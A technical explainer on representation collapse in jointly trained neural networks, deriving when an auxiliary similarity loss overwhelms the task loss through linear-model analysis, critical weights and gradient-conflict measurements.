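# Representation collapse in joint training: when an auxiliary similarity loss overwhelms the task loss

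## What is representation collapse, and why does a similarity loss cause it?

Representation collapse is a training failure in which a neural network maps different inputs to the same internal vector, or to vectors that vary along far fewer dimensions than they have. Later layers receive only these vectors, so they cannot recover the lost differences between inputs. Researchers know the problem best from self-supervised learning, where a network learns from unlabelled data by comparing altered copies of the same input. It can also occur when a network learns from labels and such comparisons together.

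Take an image classifier that sorts photos into ten kinds of animal. Its *encoder*, which makes up most of the network, turns a photo into a vector of perhaps 512 numbers, the photo's *representation* or embedding. A *task head*, here a single layer, turns the representation into ten class probabilities, and the *task loss* measures how far those probabilities lie from the correct label. Suppose the developers also want the classifier to ignore how a photo is framed. They cut two crops from each photo (two *views* of one input), pass both through the encoder, and add a *similarity loss*, which falls as the two representations move closer together. Updating one encoder on both losses at once is *joint training*. The total loss is

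L = L_task + λ · L_sim

where the *similarity weight* λ sets how much the second term counts.

Losses of this form are in current use. *ActiveAugment* (2026), for instance, trains an image classifier on cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, plus λ times a loss that compares original and augmented images. Its second term is *contrastive*: it pulls images of the same class together and also pushes images of different classes apart. That push matters a great deal, as will become clear. The plain similarity loss has only the pull. For an encoder f and two views x₁ and x₂, its simplest version is half the average squared distance:

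L_sim = ½ E‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖²

### The constant encoder

*VJEPA* (2026) gives the usual formal definition of collapse, in which the encoder f maps every input x to the same constant vector c, so f(x) = c. The representations of any two views then differ by c − c = 0, so L_sim is zero, the lowest value a squared distance can take. Adding a network that predicts one representation from the other does not rule out collapse. As *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) points out, the encoder and that network can together bring the squared prediction error to zero by mapping every observation to one constant vector.

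A constant encoder minimizes the similarity loss, but it makes the classifier no better than guessing on the task. The head receives the same vector for every photo, so it must output the same ten probabilities each time. The best it can do is output the class frequencies. If the ten kinds of animal are equally common, cross-entropy is then ln 10, about 2.30, and accuracy is 10%.

An encoder that gives both crops of a photo the same vector, but gives each photo a different vector, also has a perfect similarity score (L_sim = 0). This is the encoder the developers want, but the similarity loss does not favour it over the collapsed encoder.

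*The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (2026) analyses a loss that also pushes representations apart, by requiring the model to pick the true outcome from B candidates. A constant encoder scores log B on this loss, the same as a uniform guess. If some encoder places true outcomes closer than average ones, then there are encoders with a lower loss arbitrarily close to any constant encoder. Under a plain prediction loss, by contrast, a constant encoder reaches the global minimum. The result does not show that an optimiser will escape collapse, because an exactly constant encoder can receive zero gradient under either loss.

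*VJEPA* proves that a constant encoder cannot be a global minimum of its probabilistic prediction loss. The proof assumes that the branch supplying the targets still gives different inputs different distributions. When that branch is a copy of the same encoder, this assumption amounts almost to the conclusion itself.

### Complete and dimensional collapse

The constant encoder is the extreme case, called *complete collapse*. In *dimensional collapse*, representations still differ, but only along a few of the available directions. For example, the encoder might still represent each photo with 512 numbers, but all the variation between photos might lie in a plane.

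Hua, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning*, deliberately produced both kinds of collapse. They trained a ResNet-18, a small standard image network, on the ten-class photo set CIFAR-10, using only the squared distance between views as the loss, without labels or any safeguard against collapse. They repeated the run with batch normalisation on the output, which rescales each dimension to unit variance, and again with a version that also removes correlations between dimensions. They then fitted a linear classifier to the learned features.

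| Output layer | Accuracy | Standard deviation per dimension | Correlation between dimensions | Final training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 35.44% | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Batch normalisation | 70.85% | 1.00 | 0.99 | 7.01 |
| Decorrelated batch normalisation | 84.41% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 39.04 |

Without a safeguard the outputs ended at a single point, with zero spread and zero loss. Batch normalisation forced every dimension to vary, but the 128 dimensions then varied almost in lockstep; in a version with two output dimensions, the points lay along a line. The decorrelated run had the best features and by far the highest loss. The zero in the unprotected run owes something to scale, since shrinking every vector lowers a squared distance. The two normalised runs have the same spread, though, and there too the lower loss went with the worse features. (Accuracy in the collapsed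 run stayed above the 10% chance level presumably because the spread is that of a *projector*, extra layers between the encoder and the loss, and the layers below it had kept some information.)

Collapse is often partial. In *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning*, Li, Efros and Pathak (2022) distinguish between dimensions that become constant and dimensions that still vary but can be predicted from another dimension. They studied SimSiam, whose loss does not push the representations of different images apart. It relies instead on a *predictor* (a small network on one branch that predicts the other branch's representation) and a *stop-gradient* (no gradient flows through the other branch). When they trained a ResNet-18 this way on 1% of the ImageNet photo set, they saw no collapse. With 5% or more, about 80 of the 512 singular values, which measure the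 spread along independent directions, fell to zero. In their account, a more collapsed representation varies less and is easier to predict, so the similarity loss improves while the features get worse.

Partial collapse can occur even with a contrastive loss. In *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021) trained the contrastive method SimCLR on ImageNet and found that some of its 128 embedding dimensions had no variance. Meta AI's *Understanding and mitigating dimensional collapse in contrastive learning methods* (2022) reports that about 30 dimensions collapsed.

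Two other phenomena have similar names. In *neural collapse*, which occurs late in the training of classifiers, the variation within each class vanishes while the class means spread out evenly. In *model collapse*, generative models degrade because they train on the output of earlier models.

### Which directions disappear first

A linear encoder shows why training drifts towards the constant solution, and in what order information disappears. Let the encoder be a matrix W, so that the representation of x is Wx. Write each view as the photo's average view plus a random change: x₁ = x̄ + e₁ and x₂ = x̄ + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are independent with mean zero and covariance C. The matrix C records how much two views of one photo differ, and in which directions. In the difference between the views x̄ cancels, and e₁ − e₂ has covariance 2C, so

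L_sim = ½ E‖W(e₁ − e₂)‖² = tr(W C Wᵀ)

The gradient with respect to W is 2WC. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the encoder obeys

dW/dt = −2WC

with the solution W(t) = W(0) exp(−2Ct). Along an eigenvector vₖ of C whose eigenvalue is cₖ, this becomes

W(t)vₖ = exp(−2cₖt) · W(0)vₖ

Every direction shrinks exponentially, at a rate proportional to the variance between views in that direction. In *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021) derived a more general equation that also covers a predictor and weight decay (a steady pull of all weights towards zero). Their equation reduces to the one above when there is no predictor or weight decay and gradients flow through both branches.

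Suppose the developers also distort the colours of the crops heavily, so that the view variance is 1 for colour, 0.1 for texture and 0.01 for body shape. At t = 2 the encoder keeps 2% of its initial response to colour, 67% of its response to texture and 96% of its response to shape. At t = 20 the response to colour is practically zero, texture is down to 2%, and shape is still at 67%. Shape reaches 2% only at t = 200. For most of this process the representations still differ from photo to photo, but along fewer and fewer directions, so dimensional collapse comes before complete collapse.

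If views differ equally in all directions, every direction shrinks at the same rate and the cloud of representations contracts without changing shape, so there is no stage of dimensional collapse. If views never differ in some direction, its cₖ is zero and the encoder never loses that direction, so Tian and colleagues prove that W goes to zero only under the condition that the slowest decay rate stays above zero. They also show that a stop-gradient without a predictor does not prevent collapse, because the equation becomes dW/dt = −WC, which is the same decay at half the speed.

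These equations don't include the variance between different photos, so a direction that separates the ten animals perfectly decays at the same rate as a useless one with the same view variance. The similarity loss erases colour first even if colour distinguishes two of the species.

The damage to the classifier comes from unequal shrinkage. If every representation becomes ten times smaller, L_sim falls to a hundredth of its value, but multiplying a linear head's weights by ten can restore its old outputs. At t = 20 in the example, however, the response to colour has fallen by a factor of about 10¹⁷ relative to the response to shape, which puts it far below the rounding error of the arithmetic normally used to train networks.

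Deep networks are not linear, but they do seem to begin near the collapsed state. *SADL* (2026) studies models that predict the next representation in control tasks, and finds that from initialisation a component common to all inputs dominates the encoder's output. Half of its ten baseline runs collapsed, although those runs had a regulariser on the projector's output. The projector's batch normalisation removed the common component before the regulariser could act on it. Imbue's *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) describes the same region from the other side. Under three losses with built-in protection against collapse, embeddings started out close to a point and then gained one dimension at a time, with a step down in the loss at each gain. (Those experiments used smaller initial weights than usual, which sharpens the steps.)

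A network's depth also biases its embedding toward low rank. Jing and colleagues show that in a two-layer linear network trained with a contrastive loss, each layer's singular values grow at rates proportional to their own size. Directions that start small therefore fall further behind, and the embedding ends up with low rank even when the views hardly differ.

### What changes with cosine similarity

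Most practical methods compare the angle between two representations and ignore their length. The loss is then 1 − cos(f(x₁), f(x₂)), or simply the negative cosine. Hua and colleagues note that for vectors of length one, the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine. Minimizing the cosine loss is therefore equivalent to minimizing the squared distance between the representations after scaling them to length one.

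Shrinking every vector doesn't reduce a cosine similarity loss, because multiplying all representations by 0.1 leaves every angle unchanged. In *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*, Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025) show that the gradient of the cosine with respect to a representation z is perpendicular to z and has size sin(φ)/‖z‖, where φ is the angle between the two views. By Pythagoras, a step perpendicular to a vector can only lengthen it, so gradient descent on this loss never shortens a representation. Longer vectors then turn more slowly. The paper's upper bound on the gain in similarity per step falls with the square of the length, so doubling the length cuts the bound to a quarter. Weight decay can still shorten representations, because it acts on the weights directly.

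A cosine loss still allows representations to collapse to a single direction. If they all point the same way, every cosine equals 1 and the loss is at its minimum, whatever their lengths. A linear encoder without a bias term cannot quite do this, because it maps x and −x to opposite vectors, but it can come close by mapping every input onto a single line. Two views of an input then have cosine 1 unless they fall on opposite sides of zero. If the encoder uses a direction along which views barely differ, the loss is nearly minimal and the representation is one-dimensional. An encoder with a bias term, which most networks have, can set W = 0 and output the bias for every input, so the representations collapse completely without shrinking.

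*Implicit variance regularization in non-contrastive SSL* (Halvagal, Laborieux and Zenke, 2022) reports a compatible result for linear networks whose predictor follows a fixed formula. When gradients flow through both branches, squared distance drives the representation towards zero, while cosine similarity makes the largest mode diverge, so one direction comes to dominate. The decay rate for squared distance is proportional to (1 − p)², where p is the predictor's strength along a direction, so it is zero at p = 1. Tian and colleagues still find decay at p = 1, where the predictor does nothing and only the variance between views drives the decay. The formula of Halvagal and colleagues gives zero there because it has no term for that variance.

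Cosine similarity has an advantage over squared distance once the safeguards are in place. Bao (2023), in *Feature Normalization Prevents Collapse of Non-contrastive Learning Dynamics*, analysed a linear model with a predictor and a stop-gradient. Strong weight decay can leave zero as the only stable outcome under squared distance, whereas with cosine similarity a stable non-zero state emerges as the vectors' lengths fall. In Bao's tests on CIFAR-10, SimSiam's accuracy stayed well above chance at weight decay much heavier than the default.

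### The shape of the loss around the collapsed point

Whether an encoder can stay collapsed depends on the loss in the immediate neighbourhood of W = 0. Ziyin, Lubana and colleagues (2022), in *What Shapes the Loss Landscape of Self Supervised Learning?*, expanded several common losses around that point for a linear encoder and found that they share one form:

L = −tr(W B Wᵀ) + (a fourth-order term that is never negative)

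Odd-order terms vanish because rotating all representations together leaves the loss unchanged. The eigenvalues of the matrix B then determine which directions the encoder represents. If an eigenvalue is positive, the loss falls as the encoder begins to respond to the corresponding direction, so the encoder moves away from zero. If it is negative, that direction is absent at every stationary point of the loss, and changing the optimiser or starting point cannot bring it back. If all eigenvalues are negative, the origin is an isolated local minimum and collapse is complete.

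For the plain squared distance, B is −C, which has no positive eigenvalues whatever the data look like. This agrees with the exponential decay above. In InfoNCE, the standard contrastive loss, pulling together views of the same photo again contributes tr(WCWᵀ). Pushing apart different photos contributes −tr(WCWᵀ) − tr(WAWᵀ), where A is the covariance of the photos themselves, because crops of different photos differ both in content and in their random changes. The terms in C cancel, so B equals A and the encoder grows along every direction in which the data vary.

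Here Ziyin and colleagues contradict Jing and colleagues, who had concluded that a direction collapses under InfoNCE when its view variance exceeds its data variance. Jing and colleagues' proof treats a set of weights as fixed, although they depend on the encoder. As W shrinks, those weights become nearly equal and the cancellation applies, so Ziyin and colleagues' analysis seems right near the origin. The dimensions that vanish in SimCLR therefore need another explanation. SimCLR's version of the loss leaves the matching pair out of its denominator, which changes B to A − C/N for N examples, but this correction is tiny when N is in the thousands. Weight decay seems a more likely cause, because its strength is subtracted from every eigenvalue of B, which removes any direction in which the data vary only a little.

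Normalising the length of the representations makes a direction's collapse depend on its strength relative to the other directions. In the model of Ziyin and colleagues, which fixes the average squared length, a direction collapses when its strength falls too far below the average of the others. Adding a bias term makes complete collapse possible again, because a constant output can then satisfy the length constraint.

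To test whether this holds for real networks, the same researchers trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, then rescaled the last layer and recomputed the loss. Stronger augmentation changed the loss at scales near zero as the linear theory predicts. The agreement is qualitative, and the theory describes where minima lie rather than how training reaches them.

They also give a case where losing a direction helps. Inputs have two features, and the label depends only on the first. When the random changes between views affected the irrelevant feature strongly enough to collapse it, a regression on the learned representation improved. When the changes affected both features equally, collapse made the regression worse. For the animal classifier, this means a similarity loss helps only to the extent that the crops vary in ways unrelated to species.

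### Drive against decay

A similarity loss that only pulls representations together has only a decay term. Methods that predict one representation from another, with a stop-gradient on the target, add a term that opposes the decay. In *Drive vs. Decay*, De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues (2026) work out the balance between the two terms for joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which predict the representation of one part or view of the data from another.

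Their linear model has an encoder, a predictor, and a target encoder that slowly follows the first one as a moving average. Near the collapsed point the equations separate, approximately, into independent modes. Each mode has a driving force γ, which comes from the covariance between the visible part of the input and the target and from how well the predictor aligns with the target. It also has a decay σ, which comes from the variance of the visible part and the squared size of the predictor. Their ratio is the *stability ratio* μ = γ/σ. A mode grows or shrinks at a rate r that satisfies

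r² + (β + σ)r + βσ(1 − μ) = 0

where β is the speed at which the target follows the encoder. The two solutions multiply to βσ(1 − μ). If μ is greater than 1 that product is negative, so one solution is positive and the mode grows out of the collapsed state. If μ is less than 1, the mode dies away. Since β only multiplies the last term, changing it alters how fast this happens and not which way it goes.

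The same scheme applies to the two noisy crops from the earlier derivation, with a stop-gradient and no predictor. The drive along a direction is the variance the two views share, aₖ, and the decay is the total variance of a single view, aₖ + cₖ. Their ratio, μ, is below 1 in any direction where the views differ, so every such direction collapses, as Tian and colleagues found. A predictor can change the outcome because the drive scales with its size and the decay with its size squared, so halving its weights doubles μ.

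De Melo Costa and colleagues tested the boundary at μ = 1 on more than 800 configurations of a JEPA with a linear encoder, using three tabular datasets and varying the predictor's initial size and the share of columns hidden from the encoder. Performance dropped sharply near the predicted boundary. With most columns visible, increasing the predictor's initial size from small to large lowered normalised accuracy from 0.872 to 0.586. The final training loss also fell, from 0.098 to 0.031, so a lower loss again accompanied a worse representation. The number of modes with μ above 1 should also limit how many directions the representation can use. Effective rank measures how many directions are in use, and its correlation with the number of these modes across runs was 0.91 on two of the datasets and 0.62 on the third.

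The boundary predicts the outcome of training less reliably than those figures suggest. With small predictors but most columns hidden, the median μ at the start was 2.46, well on the learning side, yet effective rank fell during training from 11.1 to 4.6 and normalised accuracy reached only 0.509. De Melo Costa and colleagues describe μ = 1 as a local criterion at initialisation, proven for linear models, and treat its extension to image networks as an empirical prediction. A mode that escapes the origin can evidently still be lost later in training. The equations also contain no task loss. In joint training, the gradient from the labels adds a term to dW/dt that, unlike the drive and the decay, need not vanish when W is zero.

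## How can the similarity loss overpower the task loss?

A task loss can pull an encoder out of the collapsed state, but its gradient reaches the encoder through the task head, and the head can learn only from the encoder's output. As an illustration, the smallest model with both parts has one weight for the encoder and one for the head, and is simple enough to solve exactly.

Let each input carry a signal s with mean zero and variance 1, and let the target be the signal itself, y = s. The two views are x = s + n and x′ = s + n′, where n and n′ are independent noise with variance σ². The encoder outputs z = wx and the head predicts ŷ = vz. With squared error as the task loss and the squared distance between views as the similarity loss (without the factor of ½ in the earlier definition),

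L_task = E(vwx − s)² = 1 − 2vw + (1 + σ²)v²w²

L_sim = E(wx − wx′)² = 2σ²w²

The task loss depends only on the product vw, while the similarity loss depends only on w. The task loss is lowest when vw = 1/(1 + σ²), which leaves an error of σ²/(1 + σ²). For σ² = 0.5, the best product is 2/3 and the error is 0.33, which can't be reduced further because the head's input is a noisy view. Always predicting zero gives an error of 1.

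### If the head can grow freely

If nothing limits the size of v, the head can make up for any loss of scale, as before. Shrinking w from 1 to 0.1 and raising v from 0.67 to 6.7 leaves the task error at 0.33, while the similarity loss falls from 1 to 0.01. Both losses approach their best values together, however large λ is, so they do not conflict at the optimum.

Strictly speaking there is no optimum, because at w = 0 the task error jumps to 1. Ziyin, Li and Meng's general result has the same gap: Ziyin, Li and Meng (2022), in *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network*, prove that a best solution exists when every layer has some weight decay, and note that it may not exist if one layer has none. (Comparing the two predictions instead of the two representations, as the Π-model does, would make it pointless to shrink w and raise v.)

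### If the head pays for its size

In practice weight decay usually limits the head. Add a penalty μv² to the total loss. For a fixed product a = vw, the two penalties add up to 2λσ²w² + μa²/w². This sum is smallest when its two terms are equal, and it then comes to 2ca, where

c = √(2λσ²μ)

The total loss becomes 1 − 2(1 − c)a + (1 + σ²)a², which is lowest at

vw = (1 − c)/(1 + σ²) if c < 1, and vw = 0 if c ≥ 1

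The representation therefore disappears at a finite similarity weight, λ_crit = 1/(2σ²μ). Below that weight, the task error is (σ² + λ/λ_crit)/(1 + σ²), which rises linearly with λ from the noise floor to 1 at λ_crit. For σ² = 0.5 and μ = 0.1, the critical weight is 10.

| λ | Encoder weight w | Head weight v | Similarity loss | Task error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.600 | 0.34 |
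| 1 | 0.38 | 1.20 | 0.144 | 0.40 |
| 2.5 | 0.26 | 1.29 | 0.067 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 1.18 | 0.028 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.004 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

As λ increases to 2.5, a quarter of the way to its critical value, the head grows and makes up for part of the encoder's loss of scale. Beyond that, the head shrinks too, because a large head weight no longer reduces the task loss enough to offset its penalty. The similarity loss improves with each row of the table.

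The threshold is sharp because the combined penalty is proportional to a rather than a². A squared penalty has zero slope at a = 0, so it can shrink a signal but never remove it. The penalty 2ca has slope 2c everywhere, while the task loss initially falls at a rate of 2 as a increases from zero. Once c reaches 1, the penalty rises at least as fast as the task loss falls.

In this model the similarity loss is exactly weight decay on the encoder, with strength 2λσ², so older results on weight decay apply. Ziyin, Li and Meng study a linear network with one hidden layer, a one-dimensional label, and decay strengths γ_w and γ_u on its two layers. They prove that setting all weights to zero is the best solution exactly when ‖E[xy]‖² ≤ γ_w γ_u. Here E[xy] = 1, γ_w = 2λσ² and γ_u = μ, which gives the same critical λ.

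With many input directions, the penalty can remove them one at a time. *Representation Costs in Data Science* (2026) restates the known result that weight decay on two linear layers is equivalent to penalising the nuclear norm of their product, which is the sum of its singular values. A similarity loss differs only in weighting each direction by how much views vary along it. Each direction of the map from input to prediction then has its own threshold, and the weakest disappear first. If the target is y = bs, the critical weight becomes b²/(2σ²μ). At the settings above, a distinction with b = 0.3 disappears at λ = 0.9, while one with b = 1 remains up to λ = 10. This is dimensional collapse with a task loss present, and the average task error may barely rise.

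However, a decay of μ = 0.1 is very heavy. With μ = 0.001, which Ziyin and colleagues used to train a ResNet-18 with SimCLR, the critical weight would be 1,000. So at ordinary settings, with a label for every example, the joint optimum probably keeps most of the signal. A shortage of labels and the path that training takes towards the optimum both make the danger more realistic.

### Fewer labels

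Joint training often uses a large unlabelled dataset in which only a fraction q of the examples have labels. If the code sums the task loss over the labelled examples but divides by the size of the whole batch, the task term becomes q·L_task, while the similarity loss keeps its full strength. Repeating the calculation gives collapse when c ≥ q, so

λ_crit = q²/(2σ²μ)

With labels for 10% of the batch, the critical weight falls from 10 to 0.1. At the lighter decay of 0.001, it falls from 1,000 to 10 with 10% labels and to 0.1 with 1%. The critical weight scales with the square of the labeled fraction q because the task loss has to sustain both the encoder weight and the head weight. Near zero, each one's growth depends on the other, and labeling only a fraction q of the batch multiplies both effects by q.

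Dividing by the number of labelled examples instead removes the effect on average, though it also makes the gradient noisier, which this model does not include. Both versions are natural ways to write a masked loss, so it is easy to choose the wrong one.

Munia, Nayla and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, use the second convention, so their benchmark doesn't test the square law. It does show that joint training can perform badly even when every label is available. They trained eight self-supervised methods either jointly with the task, weighting the two losses equally, or in a separate pretraining stage. On chest X-ray segmentation with Barlow Twins, which matches two views while decorrelating the dimensions, joint training reached an overlap score of 0.63, compared with 0.93 after pretraining. On CIFAR-10 the same method did better jointly, with 69%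 accuracy compared with 52%, but the pretrained encoder was frozen in that test, which put pretraining at a disadvantage. Munia and colleagues attribute the failures to interference between the objectives but did not isolate the cause, so collapse is one of several possible explanations.

### The feedback between head and encoder

Under gradient flow the two weights change as follows:

dw/dt = 2v[1 − (1 + σ²)vw] − 4λσ²w

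dv/dt = 2w[1 − (1 + σ²)vw] − 2μv

The bracketed term is the part of the signal that the prediction still lacks. The first equation multiplies it by the head's weight, because backpropagation passes the error through the head to reach the encoder. The second multiplies it by the encoder's weight, because the gradient for the head's weight is proportional to the representation the head receives. If both weights are small, both task gradients are small, even though the error is at its largest.

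The similarity loss does not depend on the head, so it acts directly on the encoder from the first step, when the head's weights are still random or zero. If it shrinks the representation before the head has learned anything, the head has nothing to learn from, and the encoder receives hardly any task gradient to counter the shrinkage.

In the animal classifier, too, the head's average gradient is zero once every photo has the same representation and the head has learned the class frequencies. The encoder can still receive a gradient for each photo if the head's weights differ between classes. Similarly, in the two-weight model, dw/dt = 2v at w = 0, so a non-zero head weight v can move the encoder's weight w away from zero. But weight decay gradually removes any differences between classes that the head started with, and in the two-weight model the task gradient is zero once both w and v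 are zero.

Li and Huang (2026), in *Task-Driven Kernel Flows*, derive the same feedback for wide networks with a linear head. They model the features as freely adjustable and assume that the head adapts much faster than they do. In their simplest case, one example with label y and squared feature length k, the features obey

dk/dt = 2γk·y²/(γ + k)² − 2δk

where γ is the weight decay on the head and δ the decay on the features. The growth term vanishes as k approaches zero. If y² is below γδ, decay is stronger everywhere and the feature dies out. This is once more a comparison between the squared signal and the product of two penalties.

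A fast head does not change the threshold, but it makes escape from collapse much faster. In the two-weight model with μ = 0.1 and λ = 9, just below the critical weight, a small signal grows at a rate of 0.02 when both weights learn at the same speed. If the head is always fully adapted, v is close to w/μ near zero, and the signal grows at a rate of 2.

### Training that only looks collapsed

Remove the weight decay again, so that μ = 0. The joint optimum now keeps the whole signal at any λ, and the collapsed point w = v = 0 is always unstable. Close to that point the brackets equal 1, and the fastest-growing combination of the two weights grows at the rate

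r = 2(√(1 + λ²σ⁴) − λσ²)

For λ = 0 this is 2. For λ = 100 and σ² = 0.5 it is about 0.02, still positive but a hundred times slower.

Suppose both weights start at 0.1. Without a similarity loss, the task error falls to 0.5 at about t = 1. With λ = 100, the encoder weight first drops to about 0.001, which takes until t = 0.05. From then on the two weights grow together by about 2% per unit of time. At t = 100 the task error is still 0.99, and it reaches 0.5 only at about t = 280. With a learning rate of 0.001, that is roughly 280,000 steps instead of 1,000. Anyone who stopped the run after 50,000 steps would find a flat task loss, a similarity loss near zero and almost no variation in the representation, and would reasonably call it collapsed. (Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, would shorten the plateau in this noise-free model.)

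With weight decay on the head, the growth rate falls to zero as λ approaches its critical value. Ziyin and colleagues point out the same slowdown for purely self-supervised losses. At the threshold, the loss has no curvature along the vanishing direction, so learning in that direction effectively stops. Runs just below and just above the threshold are therefore hard to tell apart within a normal training budget.

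Deeper networks can get permanently stuck at zero. In a linear network with three layers, the task gradient on each weight near zero is proportional to the product of the other two weights, while weight decay is proportional to the weight itself. If all weights are 0.01, the task gradient is on the order of 0.0001, so even weak decay can exceed it as the weights shrink further. Ziyin, Li and Meng prove that with two or more hidden layers and some decay on every layer, zero is always a local minimum, even when a much better solution exists. If the task signal is weak, common initialisation schemes can start a network in the region where training leads to zero. In their experiments, increasing weight decay reduced a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 to the performance of a trivial model, as it does a deep linear network. This never happened to a plain linear regressor. For joint training, this suggests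 that a similarity loss weighted well below the critical λ of the two-weight model could still cause permanent collapse by pushing the weights into that region early on.

A network can also learn the task first and lose it later. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, trained small networks on CIFAR-10 and MNIST to place each image close to a trainable vector for its class. Training accuracy rose quickly and then declined, while the loss kept falling and the class vectors moved closer together.

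Yao and colleagues attribute the collapse to examples that cannot be assigned cleanly to one class. In a simplified model, a fraction r of the examples is pulled towards all classes at once, and these examples slowly draw the class vectors into one point. Fitting proceeds at a rate γ and collapse at about γr, so with r = 5% the collapse takes about twenty times as long as the fitting. If r is zero, the classes stay apart. This setup differs from the loss L_task + λL_sim because its targets can move, and they say that fixed labels would rule out this kind of collapse. But their experiments show that when the targets are learned, good training accuracy early in a run does not guarantee that the classes will stay apart.

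### Conflicting gradients

In the two-weight model the encoder has a single weight, so the two losses can only agree or disagree on its direction. In a real encoder they can disagree to any degree. Let g_task and g_sim be the gradients of the two losses with respect to the encoder's weights. Their cosine and the ratio of their norms are

cos φ = (g_task · g_sim)/(‖g_task‖ ‖g_sim‖) and R = λ‖g_sim‖/‖g_task‖

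Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients *conflicting* if the cosine of the angle between them is negative. Some systems set the loss weight from the norms of the two gradients, as *From Pixels, Without Pre-training* (2026) does for a contrastive loss.

Suppose an encoder has two weights, one for its response to shape and one for its response to colour. At some training step, the task gradient is g_task = (−4, −3) and the similarity gradient is g_sim = (0, 5). Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the task loss pushes towards a stronger response to both features, while the similarity loss pushes towards a weaker response to colour. Both gradients have norm 5, and the cosine of the angle between them is −15/25 = −0.6.

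With λ = 1 the combined gradient is (−4, 2), so the response to shape grows and the response to colour shrinks. The task loss still falls, at a rate of 10 per unit of step size, compared with 25 for the task gradient alone. With λ = 4 the combined gradient is (−4, 17), and the task loss rises at a rate of 35. For small steps in general, the task loss changes at the rate

−‖g_task‖²(1 + R cos φ)

so it rises when R·|cos φ| exceeds 1 and the cosine is negative. In the example that happens above λ = 1.67. Between λ = 0.6 and λ = 1.67 the task loss keeps improving while the response to colour shrinks, which is why a falling task loss is weak evidence that nothing is disappearing.

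Yu and colleagues argue that conflict between gradients is not harmful in itself, since the sum of the gradients is still the right direction for the sum of the losses. They say it does harm when the gradients also differ greatly in norm and the curvature is high, so that each step overestimates the gain on the dominant loss and underestimates the damage to the other. A heavily weighted similarity loss creates both conditions in the two-weight model, where its curvature along w is 200 when λ = 100.

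A single measurement of the cosine between the two losses' gradients can be misleading. In *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) give an example with one parameter θ, a main loss (θ − 10)² and an auxiliary loss θ², which pulls towards zero as a similarity loss does. At θ = −20 both gradients point the same way and the cosine is 1, but at θ = 5 they point in opposite directions and it is −1. Du and colleagues stress that the cosine is a local quantity and cannot show how training will end. They also tested a rule that ignores the auxiliary gradient whenever the cosine is negative. On pairs of unrelated ImageNet classes, the rule did not start blocking the harmful gradient until around step 15,000, possibly because estimates from small batches are noisy.

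The cosine is even less informative once training has converged. At a stationary point of the total loss, g_task = −λg_sim, so the cosine is −1 and R is 1 (ignoring weight decay on the encoder). In the table above, this is true both at λ = 0.1, where task performance has barely dropped, and at λ = 9, where nearly all of it is lost. At complete collapse, both gradients in that model are zero and the cosine is undefined.

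Measurements of gradient conflict in large networks vary. *MTV* (2026), which trains one image encoder on several objectives, reports an average cosine of 0.18 between its vision-language and self-supervised gradients, with conflict in 21.4% of batches and gradient norms within a factor of 1.23 of each other. In *AcrossVAM2.0* (2026), which adapts a video generator with an auxiliary loss on how points move between frames, the average cosine over the last 100 steps was within 0.004 of zero, but the gradients conflicted in 41% to 58% of those steps, depending on the random seed. The paper takes this as evidence of recurrent conflict hidden by the average. That may be right, but two unrelated gradients in a network with millions of weights would also have a cosine near zero that is negative about half the time.

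The most direct test provides little evidence that gradient conflict is a warning sign. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?*, trained a small transformer in 63 configurations to generate coloured grids and answer questions about them. A quarter of the way through training, no measure of gradient direction had both a correlation of at least 0.3 with the final balance between the two skills and a confidence interval that excluded zero. Of the seven methods, the one with the least conflict at the end of training had the lowest question-answering accuracy, 39%. Suppressing conflict did not change the final balance.

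The ratio of norms correlated with the outcome at −0.65, but only because it separated out the runs that had failed to learn generation. Among the other runs, the correlation was 0.02. Effective rank was a better predictor than any measure of conflict. Neither objective was a similarity loss and the testbed was tiny, so the result may not carry over, but it is still a good reason not to diagnose collapse from a negative cosine.

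### Useful and harmful invariance

A similarity loss is meant to remove variation. A classifier that ignores how a photo is framed may use fewer directions in its representation, but it has lost no information it needs. Labels can also reduce the number of directions without any similarity loss. Li and Huang prove that in their model, with weight decay and C outputs, the features at any stable endpoint occupy at most C directions. For the animal classifier, that would be at most ten out of 512. Low rank is therefore harmful only if the missing directions carried information about the label.

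The similarity loss starts to harm the task when views of the same photo differ in something the task needs. Suppose the developers change the colours of the crops at random, and the label is the colour of the animal's coat. The similarity loss then rewards the encoder for discarding the colour that the head has to predict. The two-weight model quantifies this effect if s stands for whichever feature determines the label. The table uses μ = 0.1 and the view variances from the earlier example of colour, texture and body shape.

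| Feature that determines the label | View variance σ² | Critical λ | Task error as λ approaches 0 | Task error at λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | 5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Texture | 0.1 | 50 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Body shape | 0.01 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

At the same weight, the same similarity loss does little harm to a task about shape but ruins a task about colour. Part of the error in the first row comes from the altered photos, because a head given randomly recoloured animals has an error of 0.50 even at a negligible λ. Computing the task loss on the original photos removes that part, and the error becomes λ/λ_crit. But the critical weight stays at 5 because the similarity loss still penalises any response to colour.

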